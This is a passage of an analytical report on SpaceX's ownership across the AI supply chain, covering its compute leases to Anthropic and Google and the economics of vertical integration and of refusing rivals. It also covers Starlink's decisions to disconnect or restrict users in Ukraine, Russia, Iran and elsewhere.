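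SpaceX has relevant experience, since it mass-produces satellites, links them by laser and launches them more cheaply than anyone else. A few working data-centre satellites by 2028 or soon after seem plausible. It is much less certain that a large constellation can ever undercut data centres on the ground, because the savings from free sunlight would have to exceed the cost of launching and replacing the hardware. SpaceX concedes in its prospectus that the project involves unproven technology and may never be commercially viable, although it also calls itself "the only company capable of building orbital AI compute at scale".

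If orbital data centres did prove economical, SpaceX's two chains would become one. Its rockets would launch its data centres, and its network would connect them to users. Competitors that wanted their own orbital data centres might have to buy launches from SpaceX, as some satellite operators already do.

### The failed merger with Tesla

Musk also hoped to bring in Tesla, the electric-car company he runs. It makes large batteries that data centres use, designs its own chips and is developing humanoid robots. In October, Rao and Hoffman (2026) reported in *SpaceX and Tesla mega-merger under discussion* that he wanted the two companies to work more closely on chip design, robotics and software.

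Merger talks between SpaceX and Tesla ended on 7 December 2026. The special committees negotiating for the two companies could not agree on a valuation or other terms, according to ABC News' *SpaceX, Tesla end merger talks after failing to agree on valuation* (2026). SpaceX then dissolved its committee and said it would pursue its "stand-alone strategy". Musk had publicly supported a merger but stayed out of the negotiations because of his conflict of interest. Landymore notes that Musk holds only about 20% of the votes at Tesla, compared with 80% at SpaceX.

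Tesla and SpaceX have not merged, but they work closely together. They are partners in Terafab and are jointly developing Macrohard, a system of AI agents that operate computers in place of office workers. SpaceX has also installed a gigawatt-scale bank of Tesla batteries. But the two companies are separately owned, and Tesla's board can reject terms that its shareholders would not accept, whereas SpaceX's own AI division has no such board.

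### Eight companies compared

In the table below, "owned" means that a company relies mainly on its own assets or designs in a layer, and "contracted" means that it buys mainly from others. "Owned and contracted" means that it relies heavily on both. "Absent" means that it leaves the layer to its users or to companies it doesn't pay. The network layer has two columns because many companies own long-distance cables but very few own the final link to the user. For chips, the table covers only design. None of these companies manufactures its own leading AI chips. Microsoft and Meta have designed AI chips but still rely mainly on those from Nvidia and other suppliers.

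| Company | Energy | Chip design | Data centres | Long-distance network | Link to the user | Models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Owned and contracted | Contracted | Owned | Owned and contracted | Owned | Owned | Owned |
| Google | Contracted | Owned | Owned | Owned | Absent | Owned | Owned |
| Amazon | Contracted | Owned and contracted | Owned | Owned | Owned, still being built | Owned and contracted | Owned |
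| Microsoft | Contracted | Contracted | Owned | Owned | Absent | Owned and contracted | Owned |
| Meta | Contracted | Contracted | Owned | Owned | Absent | Owned | Owned |
| OpenAI | Contracted | Contracted | Contracted | Contracted | Absent | Owned | Owned |
| Anthropic | Contracted | Contracted | Contracted | Contracted | Absent | Owned | Owned |
| Alibaba | Contracted | Owned and contracted | Owned | Contracted | Absent | Owned | Owned |

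Energy is the layer these companies own least. SpaceX is a partial exception because it has used gas turbines beside its data centres in and around Memphis. Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed in December 2025 to buy the power developer Intersect. Most of their electricity still comes from power companies, so regulators and utilities have some say over how fast any of the eight can expand.

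OpenAI and Anthropic started with models and applications and contracted for nearly everything underneath. OpenAI has been designing a chip with Broadcom, but it still depends mainly on other companies' chips. Amazon and Microsoft had data centres and a huge base of business customers before they had strong models, so they bought access to other developers' models while building their own. Amazon is also the only one of the other seven companies building a satellite broadband network, Amazon Leo, which remains far behind Starlink.

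Some Chinese companies also own several layers. Alibaba designs AI chips through its subsidiary T-Head, runs one of China's largest clouds, develops the Qwen models and owns the shopping platform Taobao. However, state-owned carriers control China's telecommunications networks, and American export controls limit Alibaba's access to the most advanced chips and chip factories. Huawei has its own AI chips, cloud, phones and network equipment.

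### Is Google more complete on the ground?

Leaving aside space, Google has a stronger claim than SpaceX to be a fully integrated AI company. It has designed its own AI accelerators, tensor processing units, for more than a decade, and it uses them to train and run its Gemini models. Its own cables carry much of its traffic between continents. Gemini reaches people through products they already use, such as Google Search, Android and Chrome. SpaceX has to buy its accelerators from Nvidia, and its social network, X, reaches far fewer people than Google's products do.

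Google's layers are also more integrated than SpaceX's. Once a Gemini question enters Google's network, Google runs the rest of its route, whereas a Grok question usually travels over another company's network to a SpaceX data centre that uses Nvidia chips.

SpaceX has an advantage where Google is absent, because it can launch its own satellites and connect users who have no cable or phone mast nearby. For a clinic or an army unit in a remote area, that connection can matter more than everything Google owns, though it adds little to SpaceX's power over people in large cities who have a choice of broadband providers.

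A count of owned layers is a poor measure of power. The table lists Amazon as owning models, although many of its cloud customers choose it for Anthropic's Claude. The table also doesn't show whether a company owns enough of a layer to meet its own needs. Google, for example, has some of the largest data centres in the world but still leases computing capacity from SpaceX.

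## Computing power: renting to rivals or refusing them

Google and Anthropic sell AI models that compete with Grok, and both pay SpaceX for machines to run them on. An owner of data centres usually earns more by supplying its rivals than by shutting them out, though exceptions are more likely when compute is scarce.

### What SpaceX rents out

Anthropic signed first, in May 2026, when it was badly short of compute. It had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage were growing at a rate of 80-fold a year, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). The deal gave it all of Colossus, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and is the older of SpaceX's two main complexes.

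SpaceX could spare Colossus more easily than Colossus II because it had already moved its own training to Colossus II. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed architecture design couldn't be used*, Colossus contains a mix of chip generations. This hampers training, where thousands of chips must work in step, but matters much less for running a finished model. Anthropic soon leased part of Colossus II too. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes SpaceX's May prospectus, in which the lease already covers both.

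*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter article comparing the two companies' filings, traces how the terms then changed. The Google lease followed in June, and *SpaceX Signs Massive $920 Million Monthly Cloud Deal With Google For AI* (Tesla North, 2026) quotes its main terms.

| Lease | Full monthly price | Nvidia chips | Runs until | When either side can first give 90 days' notice |
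|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June terms | $1.25 billion | About 325,000 | May 2029 | After three months |
| Anthropic, October terms | About $3.1 billion | Not disclosed | 2029 | January and March 2027, under two agreements |
| Google | $920 million | About 110,000 | June 2029 | After 31 December 2026 |

Google's price works out at about $8,400 per chip per month, more than twice the roughly $3,800 that Anthropic was paying under the June terms. The most likely reason is that Google is getting newer chips, so the gap is not evidence that SpaceX charges one rival more than another for the same chips.

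Google also had the right to cancel if SpaceX failed to deliver the chips by the end of September, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). In late November, Musk said Google wanted more capacity, according to Kowalski's *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (2026).

### The saving from a single margin

Spengler argued that a merger removes one of two stacked profit margins. Suppose, for example, that one company owns all the data centres and another makes the only chatbot. Nobody subscribes at $100 a month, and each $1 cut in the price adds a thousand customers. Compute costs the data-centre owner $20 a month per customer, and the developer's only cost is the compute it rents.

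The developer's most profitable price is halfway between what it pays for compute and $100. Knowing this, the data-centre owner does best by charging the developer $60 per customer. The developer then charges $80 and gets 20,000 customers. The data-centre owner makes $800,000 a month and the developer $400,000.

If the two merge, compute costs the merged company only $20 per customer, and its most profitable price is $60. At that price it gets 40,000 customers and makes a profit of $1.6 million. Customers pay a quarter less than before, and the merged company earns a third more than the two did separately. Before the merger, each company set its price without counting the profit that a higher price would cost the other.

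The saving is smaller if competition has already reduced one of the margins. The right contract can also achieve much of the saving without a merger. If the data-centre owner charged $20 per customer plus a fixed monthly fee, the developer would choose the $60 price on its own. SpaceX's leases resemble such a contract because the tenant pays a flat amount for a block of capacity, so serving one more customer adds nothing to the rent until the machines are full.

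SpaceX says in its prospectus that owning its compute lets it train models faster and at lower cost. That is plausible, but the saving doesn't extend to the chips, since SpaceX still pays Nvidia's margin on every accelerator it buys.

### What a merged company gives up

A merger between a model developer and an application company can leave users worse off even if no rival loses access. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* shows how this can happen when the lost freedom to switch models outweighs the saved licence fee.

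The paper models two periods. In the first, the application company adapts an established developer's model for its users, and better adaptation means a better product. In the second, a newcomer offers another model. The company's experience with the established model makes that model cheaper to adapt again, and any information the established developer has published makes both models cheaper to adapt. The paper assumes that the two models are about equally capable, so fees and adaptation costs determine which one the company picks.

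In the main version of the merger, the application has to stay on the established model in both periods. The figures here apply the paper's formulas to the illustrative values in its charts and assume that experience is worth nothing. If the companies stay separate, the application's quality is about 3.1 in the first period and rises to 14.1 in the second, after it switches to the newcomer. If they merge, quality is 6.25 in both periods, so users gain at first and then lose more than they gained.

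With the same values, the merger raises the two companies' joint profit if experience cuts their later adaptation costs by more than about 44%, but it benefits users only if the cut exceeds about 52%. Between those figures, the companies would profit from a merger that harms their users. The exact percentages depend on invented values, but the gap shows that a profitable merger doesn't necessarily benefit customers.

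SpaceX's purchase of the coding tool Cursor is this kind of merger. Cursor combines models from several developers, and its users' programming habits are the sort of experience the paper describes. If SpaceX made Cursor rely on Grok alone, those users would lose access to models that might suit them better. The paper finds that the harm is smaller when the merged company can still use a competitor's model for some of its work.

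The model leaves out data centres and compute shortages, and the developer's only competitor is the newcomer. It is therefore more relevant to Cursor than to SpaceX's leases, where the worry is that an owner will deny rivals the compute they need.

### Why a monopolist might still welcome rivals

From the 1950s, economists and lawyers associated with the University of Chicago, including Aaron Director and Robert Bork, argued that this worry was usually misplaced. They held that a monopolist can collect only one monopoly profit from a product, and can collect all of it from the layer it already controls.

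Suppose users will pay $60 a month for a chatbot. Many developers compete to sell one, and each spends $10 per customer on everything except compute. A company that owns all the compute can charge them $50 per customer, so they just break even. If it shut them out and sold its own chatbot, it would collect $60 and spend $10. That leaves the same $50 to cover compute and profit, so the company gains nothing by taking over the chatbot business.

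If one of the developers makes a better chatbot that users will pay $70 for, the compute owner can charge up to $60 for the machines. It would lose money by replacing that developer with its own weaker product. On this argument, a company with excellent data centres and a mediocre model should rent out the data centres.

Economists have since identified conditions under which the argument fails:

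- A regulator may cap the price of the first layer. If the cap on compute were $30, the owner could not collect the other $20 as rent, but it could collect it by refusing rivals and selling its own chatbot for $60.
- The tenant may be a future competitor in the landlord's own layer. Dennis Carlton and Michael Waldman showed in 2002 that a monopolist can protect its position by weakening such a company early. Anthropic, which has begun to lease and equip data centres, is the kind of tenant that might one day compete with its landlords.
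- The rival may need a minimum size to survive. Michael Whinston showed in 1990 that excluding a competitor from part of a market can push it out altogether. Frontier developers are exposed to this because they must pay for training before they earn anything from the model.
- The owner may be unable to promise scarcity. A developer will pay a high price for compute only if it expects few competitors to get any, and the owner is always tempted to rent to one more. Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole showed in 1990 that a merger with one developer can remove that temptation, because each new tenant would now take customers from the owner's own product.

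The Chicago argument also starts from a monopoly, which SpaceX does not have in compute. Anthropic rents from several other companies, which limits SpaceX's ability to harm it, but only if those companies have spare machines when Anthropic needs them.

An owner of computing power can also harm a rival without refusing to rent to it. In 1983 Steven Salop and David Scheffman described how companies profit from raising rivals' costs, for instance by charging more for an input or delivering it late. Any owner that raises its prices risks losing the AI companies that rent from it. An owner that also sells a chatbot recovers part of that loss, because some of those companies' customers switch to its chatbot. It therefore has a reason to charge rivals somewhat more than an owner without a chatbot would.

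Anthropic says its short-term compute "costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*). It spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute in the third quarter, up from 48 cents in the second. A shortage would raise these costs whichever company supplied the compute, so they do not show that SpaceX set out to weaken a competitor.

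### When refusing a rival pays

Competition authorities use a calculation known as vertical arithmetic to judge whether a company would gain by cutting off a rival. Refusal pays if

**share of customers who switch × revenue the rival loses × owner's margin on new sales > rental profit the owner gives up**

The June terms of the Anthropic lease, at $15 billion a year, make a convenient example. The rent is a disclosed figure. The other inputs are assumptions:

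- SpaceX keeps 60 cents of each dollar of rent after electricity, staff and other costs that it would avoid if the machines stood idle. The price of the chips doesn't count, because SpaceX has already bought them. The rental profit is then $9 billion a year.
- Anthropic cannot replace the machines and loses revenue in proportion. In the third quarter it earned about $1.72 for every dollar it spent on compute, so losing $15 billion of compute would cost it about $26 billion of revenue.
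- SpaceX keeps 50 cents of each extra dollar that Grok earns.
- One-tenth of the lost revenue goes to Grok, and the rest goes to OpenAI, Google and others or disappears.

Grok would then gain $2.6 billion in revenue and $1.3 billion in profit, but SpaceX would give up $9 billion, so refusing Anthropic would cost SpaceX a net $7.7 billion a year. To break even, Grok would have to win about 70% of the revenue Anthropic lost, which is far-fetched in a market with several strong competitors.

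The larger October lease doesn't change that percentage, because the rent and Anthropic's lost revenue grow together, but it does increase the amount SpaceX would lose by refusing. At a rent of $3.1 billion a month, refusal would cost SpaceX about $19 billion a year if one-tenth of Anthropic's lost revenue switched to SpaceX.

All this assumes that the machines Anthropic leaves behind earn nothing except from Grok's new customers. In a shortage, SpaceX might find another tenant at once. If Grok's new customers needed one-tenth of the machines and SpaceX let the rest at the old price, the answer would change:

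| Under the June lease | Extra profit from Grok | Rental profit lost | Yearly gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of lost revenue switches, no new tenant | $1.3 billion | $9.0 billion | −$7.7 billion |
| 70% switches, no new tenant | $9.1 billion | $9.0 billion | +$0.1 billion |
| 10% switches, new tenant at once | $1.3 billion | $0.9 billion | +$0.4 billion |

Refusal is now slightly profitable, but the first year's gain would disappear if the machines stood empty for about 18 days before the new tenant arrived. The calculation also leaves out any customers the new tenant might win from Grok while using SpaceX's machines.

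A threat by SpaceX to cancel Anthropic's compute lease would be most credible during a shortage, when cancellation would also do the most damage. SpaceX could quickly rent the capacity to someone else, but Anthropic would have no other supplier to move to. When compute is plentiful, Anthropic could easily move and SpaceX would struggle to replace it.

In June SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator, that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or to its own models if the Anthropic agreements ended. It had a motive to say so, because it was explaining why it did not have to publish the agreements. A company must file any contract on which its business substantially depends, and SpaceX argued that its business did not depend on these.

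The claim was more convincing at the June price than it is now. A tenant paying $3.1 billion a month brings in more revenue than three tenants the size of Google, and very few companies can afford that much compute. SpaceX could probably re-let some of the capacity quickly, but finding tenants for all of it at the same price would be much harder.

### Motives other than money

The arithmetic assumes the owner wants only profit. An owner may also want to punish a competitor, please a government or stop a technology it considers dangerous. It will then refuse a rival whenever that aim is worth more to it than the money lost. Someone who controls a company with only part of its shares also bears only part of the loss. With 40% of the shares, their portion of the $7.7 billion would be about $3.1 billion.

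When the Anthropic lease was signed, Musk wrote that SpaceX would provide compute to AI companies "taking the right steps to ensure it is good for humanity". He added that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" from any company whose AI harmed humanity. Willison points out that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm. Euronews (2026) reported that the condition did not appear in the press release and that nobody had confirmed whether it was in the contract.

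Such a right could serve a good purpose if a developer really were doing something dangerous, but it would also let one competitor judge another's conduct and act on that judgment. In practice, it would mostly affect how soon SpaceX could take the machines back. Once the initial periods end in early 2027, SpaceX can give 90 days' notice without any reason. To take the machines back before then, or on shorter notice, it would need a clause like the one Musk described.

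Musk has also given an ordinary business reason for keeping the lease short. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term because "we might need the compute back at some point", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. He also promised that SpaceX would not leave Anthropic "hanging" and would give it "a reasonable off-ramp", in posts quoted in *How long is Anthropic's lease with SpaceX?* (2026). SpaceX has not carried out any threat to take capacity back, and since May it has rented Anthropic much more capacity.

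### Who depends on whom

By the autumn, Musk was telling staff that SpaceX made more money renting its machines to competitors than using them for its own products. The New York Times reported his remarks on 23 November. According to IT之家's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, he told employees that SpaceX was behind Anthropic and OpenAI in developing AI. In August he had briefly renamed a group chat of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". He made some of them justify their chip use every week and warned that anyone who wasted chips while the company was behind could lose their job.

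*Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Musk told staff to care more about how much money each chip earns than about scores on AI tests. This is close to the Chicago argument that if a competitor can earn more from a machine than its owner can, the owner should rent it out and take a share of the difference. The remarks became public through unnamed employees and internal messages, and Musk may have exaggerated how far behind SpaceX is to make its engineers work harder. Even so, SpaceX has rented out more capacity, which is consistent with the remarks.

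Compute rentals brought in less than half of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, although Udinmwen (2026) reports in *'Sell compute because we can't compete'* that they bring in more than half. The whole AI segment made up 52% of revenue. Excluding X's advertising leaves 48%, which still includes Cursor and Grok subscriptions.

One customer accounts for most of SpaceX's income from renting out computing power. SpaceX's third-quarter filing attributes 34.5% of the company's revenue, or about $5.03 billion, to a "Customer B", which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic. The same customer's share was 19.5% in the second quarter, The Next Web reported. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would lose about a third of its revenue and still have to pay for the data centres.

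Anthropic looks at least as dependent on SpaceX. It reported spending $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, almost exactly what SpaceX received from Customer B. Neither company has said these are the same payments. If they are, about half of the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure that quarter went to SpaceX.

The balance between SpaceX and Anthropic is likely to shift over the next two years. SpaceX could give notice in January and March 2027 and have all the machines back by the end of May. Anthropic expects to pay about $45.8 billion under other large contracts in the year to September 2027, but much of its planned expansion comes later. It has a further $213.8 billion of commitments, nearly all for spending after September 2027, that either depend on conditions, such as a supplier's ability to raise money, or include a right to cancel. If SpaceX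 gave notice early in 2027, Anthropic would therefore lose the capacity before it could replace it.

SpaceX may later depend on Anthropic more than the reverse. Anthropic has told investors that it intends to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its own sites open. The SpaceX lease is an obvious candidate for replacement because it is Anthropic's largest contract by monthly cost and Anthropic can leave it on 90 days' notice. SpaceX announced plans in November to spend another $74 billion on data centres in Arizona and Texas, and it will have to find uses for the new capacity.

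How long Anthropic stays with SpaceX depends largely on whether other suppliers can deliver the capacity they have promised. In October Musk wrote on X that lenders had almost stopped financing companies without substantial revenue from businesses other than AI data centres. He has an interest in saying so, since SpaceX has Starlink's revenue and most of the smaller cloud companies have nothing similar. But if he is right, some of the replacement capacity will arrive late or not at all, and Anthropic will have to keep renting from SpaceX for longer.

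The leases do show openness. SpaceX gave two direct competitors access to a great deal of compute when it could have made them wait, and Anthropic's share includes part of SpaceX's best complex. But a competitor that can use the machines only until the owner changes its mind is in a weaker position than one with a right to them. SpaceX has been open because renting pays better than refusing, and that calculation could change if Grok improved or a new tenant offered more.

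### How the cloud companies tied developers to them

Microsoft, Amazon and Google faced the same choice earlier, and they both supplied developers and invested in them. In January 2025 staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two main American competition authorities, published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received equity in the developers or a share of their revenue, along with some rights to be consulted or to restrict deals with others. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services.

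FTC staff raised concerns that such partnerships could leave other developers short of compute, make it costly for the partners to switch clouds, and give cloud companies sensitive information about a competitor's technology. The study did not conclude that any of the partnerships broke the law. As *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* notes, the rights varied considerably between partnerships, so a finding about one is weak evidence about the others.

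Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was the most exclusive, and it has loosened in stages. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's only cloud provider in return for a right of first refusal on new capacity. It gave up that right in October 2025, when OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Since April 2026 OpenAI has been free to sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft can no longer stop OpenAI from using other suppliers, but the purchase commitment still gives OpenAI a strong reason to stay.

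Anthropic's ties to Amazon and Google depend on volume in the same way. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic's amended prospectus raised the minimum commitment to Google from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion. Anthropic pays for capacity as its suppliers deliver it, even if the capacity goes unused.

A minimum spending commitment of this kind can discourage switching almost as well as an exclusivity clause. Suppose a developer has promised to pay for 100 machines in one cloud and needs only 90. If it then needs ten more, a competing cloud could offer them at half price and still lose, because the developer has already committed to paying for ten idle ones. Once it needs more than 100, it can choose any cloud for the extra machines. The commitments may restrict a company growing as fast as Anthropic only for short periods, but they would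 restrict it heavily if its growth stalled.

Amazon and Google also have less to gain than SpaceX from cutting Anthropic off. Each owns roughly 14% of Anthropic, so each would lose about $140 million for every $1 billion that a refusal took off the company's value. They would also lose chip rentals and fees from reselling Claude. Their stakes may give them influence over a rival, but they also give them a financial reason not to mistreat it.

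The deposit gives less protection against favouritism in a shortage. If Google has 100 machines to allocate and both Gemini and Claude need them, giving ten more to Gemini costs Google a little rent and a small part of Anthropic's profit. Google doesn't have to end any contract, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the decision from ordinary scheduling.

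## The network: deciding who is connected

People who lose their only internet connection lose every online service, including AI models, whereas a developer that loses its data centre can look for other machines. Starlink has cut off or limited users during wars, and it has connected people whose government was trying to keep them offline.

### How a satellite operator admits or excludes a user

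A Starlink terminal is an antenna about the size of a pizza box. It exchanges radio signals with a satellite about 550 kilometres overhead, switching to another every few minutes as the satellites move across the sky. The satellite sends the traffic down to a ground station connected to the internet, sometimes passing it through other satellites by laser first.

SpaceX can refuse service at several points along this route. Each terminal has its own identity and belongs to an account, so SpaceX can deactivate one terminal or close an account that covers hundreds. Supercluster explains that a terminal also needs its location, usually from GPS, before it can find a satellite. SpaceX divides the Earth's surface into hexagonal cells and can switch off service in any of them, a practice known as geofencing. It can also set conditions such as a maximum speed, which blocks terminals on fast drones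 without affecting those on roofs.

These controls make it easy to discriminate between users. In Euromaidan Press's *Can Starlink block Russian drones?*, an American engineer serving with Ukrainian forces says that SpaceX knows exactly where its terminals are. But it doesn't always know who is holding them, because people resell and smuggle terminals and register accounts in other countries.

A government can withdraw the national licence a satellite operator needs to sell its service and use radio frequencies legally, and it can seize ground stations on its territory. Laser links between satellites weaken the threat of seizure because they let traffic come down in another country. A government with no licence to withdraw and no ground station to seize has to find the terminals itself or jam their signals.

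### Why cables give their owners less control over individuals

Undersea cables carry nearly all data between continents. Groups of telephone companies used to build most of them, but Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon now own all or part of many cables and are the largest users of international capacity. Google owns several alone, including Curie, which links the United States and Chile. Microsoft and Meta built Marea, between the United States and Spain, with the Spanish company Telxius. In 2025 Meta announced Waterworth, a cable of more than 50,000 kilometres that will reach five continents.

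Owning a cable gives these companies cheaper capacity and first use of it, while a smaller AI developer has to pay someone else to carry its traffic. But cable owners sell capacity in bulk, mostly to other network companies, and have no individual users' accounts to close. On busy routes, a network company that one owner turns away can usually buy capacity on another cable. Small islands are more exposed, as Tonga was in 2022, when a volcanic eruption broke its only cable and it lost almost all its international capacity for five weeks.

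Fibre on land has many more owners, including telephone and cable-television companies, cities and cooperatives. A particular home may still have only one fibre provider, but a national regulator usually oversees that provider. This oversight also lets a government order all the providers to shut down together, and satellite service is most valuable during such a shutdown.

### Crimea and Kherson, 2022

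Musk has said that he refused a Ukrainian request to switch on Starlink coverage in Crimea in September 2022, when Ukraine was trying to attack Russian warships. The best-known account, in Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, was that he had ordered Starlink to disable coverage near Crimea to stop the attack. Musk replied that Crimea had never had coverage, and Isaacson later conceded that his account was flawed.

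Musk also said that American sanctions prevented SpaceX from serving Crimea without government approval. On either account, his decision affected a military operation, but refusing to extend a service is different from withdrawing one that soldiers are already using.

Reuters reported a withdrawal of that kind in July 2025. Three people familiar with the order said that around 30 September 2022 Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, where Ukraine was retaking territory from Russia. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals, according to the Reuters investigation, carried by Daily Asian Age as *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025). Surveillance drones lost their connection, and artillery units struggled to aim.

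SpaceX called the Reuters report inaccurate but did not identify an error. Four months earlier, Musk had written about cutting off Ukraine, "We would never do such a thing." The outage is well supported, because Reuters spoke separately to people inside the company and people near the front. The claim that it stopped Ukrainian troops from surrounding a Russian position at Beryslav rests on one military official and one adviser. Ukraine recaptured the town later that autumn.

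The three people believed that Musk feared Russia would respond to Ukrainian advances with nuclear weapons, a fear some senior American officials shared. Even if the fear was reasonable, nobody has identified a law, contract or government request behind the order. SpaceX had donated many of Ukraine's first terminals, and the Pentagon did not sign a contract for the service until 2023.

### Shutting out Russian troops, 2026

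SpaceX does not sell Starlink in Russia, but Russian soldiers were using smuggled terminals by 2023. SpaceX and Ukraine could not simply switch off service along the front line, because Ukrainian troops had far more terminals there, many of them bought privately and unregistered. In February 2024 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, said a cut-off in frontline areas would be "catastrophic" for Ukraine's drone operations, according to Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026).

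That changed after Russia began mounting terminals on cheap attack drones in late 2025. A distant operator could now watch live video and steer a drone into a moving target 20 to 80 kilometres behind Ukrainian lines. *Ukraine Responds to Russia's Starlink Use* (Lapaiev, 2026) lists attacks that may have used Starlink, including a January attack on a passenger train that killed six people. Two days later Fedorov, by then defence minister, said he had asked SpaceX for help.

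SpaceX started with a speed limit, reported to be between 75 and 90 kilometres an hour. Ukraine then compiled a whitelist of approved terminals. Soldiers registered through the army's battlefield management system and civilians through public service centres, according to The Insider. SpaceX disconnected terminals that were not on the list. Russian military bloggers reported on 4 February that frontline troops had lost access. Some Ukrainian soldiers who had not registered their own terminals in time also lost service, an adviser to Fedorov said in a post quoted by the Ukrainian news agency UNN.

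The adviser also said that Russian command had collapsed, but he had an interest in saying so. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, concluded more cautiously that the block was already making it harder for Russia to strike Ukrainian supply lines. Russian units still had fibre, chains of radio relays and drones that pass signals on, though all of these take more work than a satellite terminal.

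Ukraine's government decided who should have Starlink access on its territory, and SpaceX enforced the decision. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Begins Tracking Starlink Terminals to Disable Those Used by Russian Forces* reports that the cabinet approved the whitelist. Ukraine still depended on SpaceX's cooperation because it had no technical means of disconnecting the terminals itself.

### The October limits on Ukraine

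The system for excluding Russia also gave whoever controlled it a more precise way to restrict Ukraine. Ukrainian forces used special Starshield accounts that exempted their terminals from the speed limit. Starshield is the version of Starlink for governments and armed forces, and the US Department of Defense manages it.

On the night of 13–14 October 2026, Ukrainian drones on these accounts began losing connection at speeds from 72 to 161 kilometres an hour. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reports that the threshold rose to 160 kilometres an hour the next day. That was still too low for some of the drones Ukraine uses to intercept fast Russian attack drones. President Volodymyr Zelensky said on 24 October that normal speeds had returned, according to h.ua's *Генеральний інспектор Пентагону відмовився розслідувати перебої Starlink і Starshield в Україні* (2026).

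Accounts conflict over who imposed the limits. Two American officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House (The Straits Times, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, 2026). The White House called the disruption a "technical malfunction" (h.ua, *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say*, 2026). President Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, denied ordering the change. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* attributes the decision to Musk, citing people familiar with the matter.

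Musk's first explanation was that the American authorities owned and controlled Starshield, and that the military and the president set its limits. He later accused Ukraine's army of breaching Starlink's terms by guiding attack drones over the civilian network, a loophole he said no longer existed. The fullest report of that statement is from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, in *'Ukraine Military Violated Starlink Terms of Service'* (2026). The later explanation suggests that SpaceX had control, since a company decides how to enforce its own terms.

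More than one of these accounts could be true. A White House official might have asked for limits without the president's knowledge, and Musk might have chosen to impose them. A fault is hard to reconcile with either the anonymous officials' account or Musk's explanation. The dispute came while Washington was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. But the limits could not have directly prevented those attacks, because Ukraine already had no Starlink service over Russia.

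Nobody responsible for oversight has publicly settled the question. Four Republican and five Democratic senators asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate. He declined and suggested the Air Force and Space Force instead, according to Meduza's *Pentagon watchdog declines to investigate Starlink outages in Ukraine* (2026). ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026) adds that he considered the issue contractual. Two Democratic senators then gave Musk until 30 November to confirm that SpaceX had kept its records, according to YAC News' *Senate Democrats demand Elon Musk preserve SpaceX records* (2026).

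Germany reportedly pays for the service under a contract that runs until April 2027. If so, neither the government paying for it nor the army using it could prevent the interruption. The customer is in a worse position than in an ordinary dispute with a supplier, because an appeal is of little use until someone admits to making the decision.

### Iran and other places where the operator chose

During mass protests in January 2026, Iran's government cut almost all internet and telephone service for about 85 million people. Starlink was one of the few ways left to get online. SpaceX waived Starlink fees without announcing it, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Free Starlink in Iran as Internet Blackout Persists* (2026). Activists told the Associated Press that this helped protesters get details of the violence out of the country (*Free Starlink access for Iran seen as game changer for demonstrators*,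 2026).

Iran had banned Starlink. Euronews reported that possessing a terminal could mean six months to two years in prison, and importing more than ten could mean up to ten years. But the ban gave Iran no control over SpaceX, which had no Iranian licence that Iran could revoke. Iran complained to the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies, and asked it to make the United States and Norway, where Starlink is internationally registered, block the service. In November 2025, Iran told the agency that it was struggling to find the terminals itself, according to a news report on LexisNexis (2026). The American delegation had earlier treated this as a problem for Iranian border control.

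Iran therefore turned to jamming. A terminal that cannot receive GPS may be unable to locate a satellite, and its wide field of view also lets in interference. SatNews (2026) reported that SpaceX sent out a software update on 13 January to make the signal more resistant to jamming. Only people who had a working terminal and dared to use it benefited. An activist who helped Iranians get online estimated that about half the country's terminals were in use.

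That activist, Ahmad Ahmadian, told NPR he was always concerned that the technology "depends on the whims of one individual", but said this was not a major problem for Iranians at the time because the American government supported the protests (Michigan Public, 2026). The White House said that Trump and Musk had spoken about Iran. SpaceX also offered free service in Venezuela that month after American special forces seized President Nicolás Maduro. Both decisions suited American policy, so neither shows what SpaceX would do for protesters Washington did not support.

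SpaceX also disconnects users for reasons few would object to. In October 2025 it said it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam compounds in Myanmar, where criminal gangs hold people captive and force them to defraud strangers online. The case supports giving operators the power to disconnect users, but doesn't settle whether they alone should decide when to use it.

### Brazil tests cross-layer leverage

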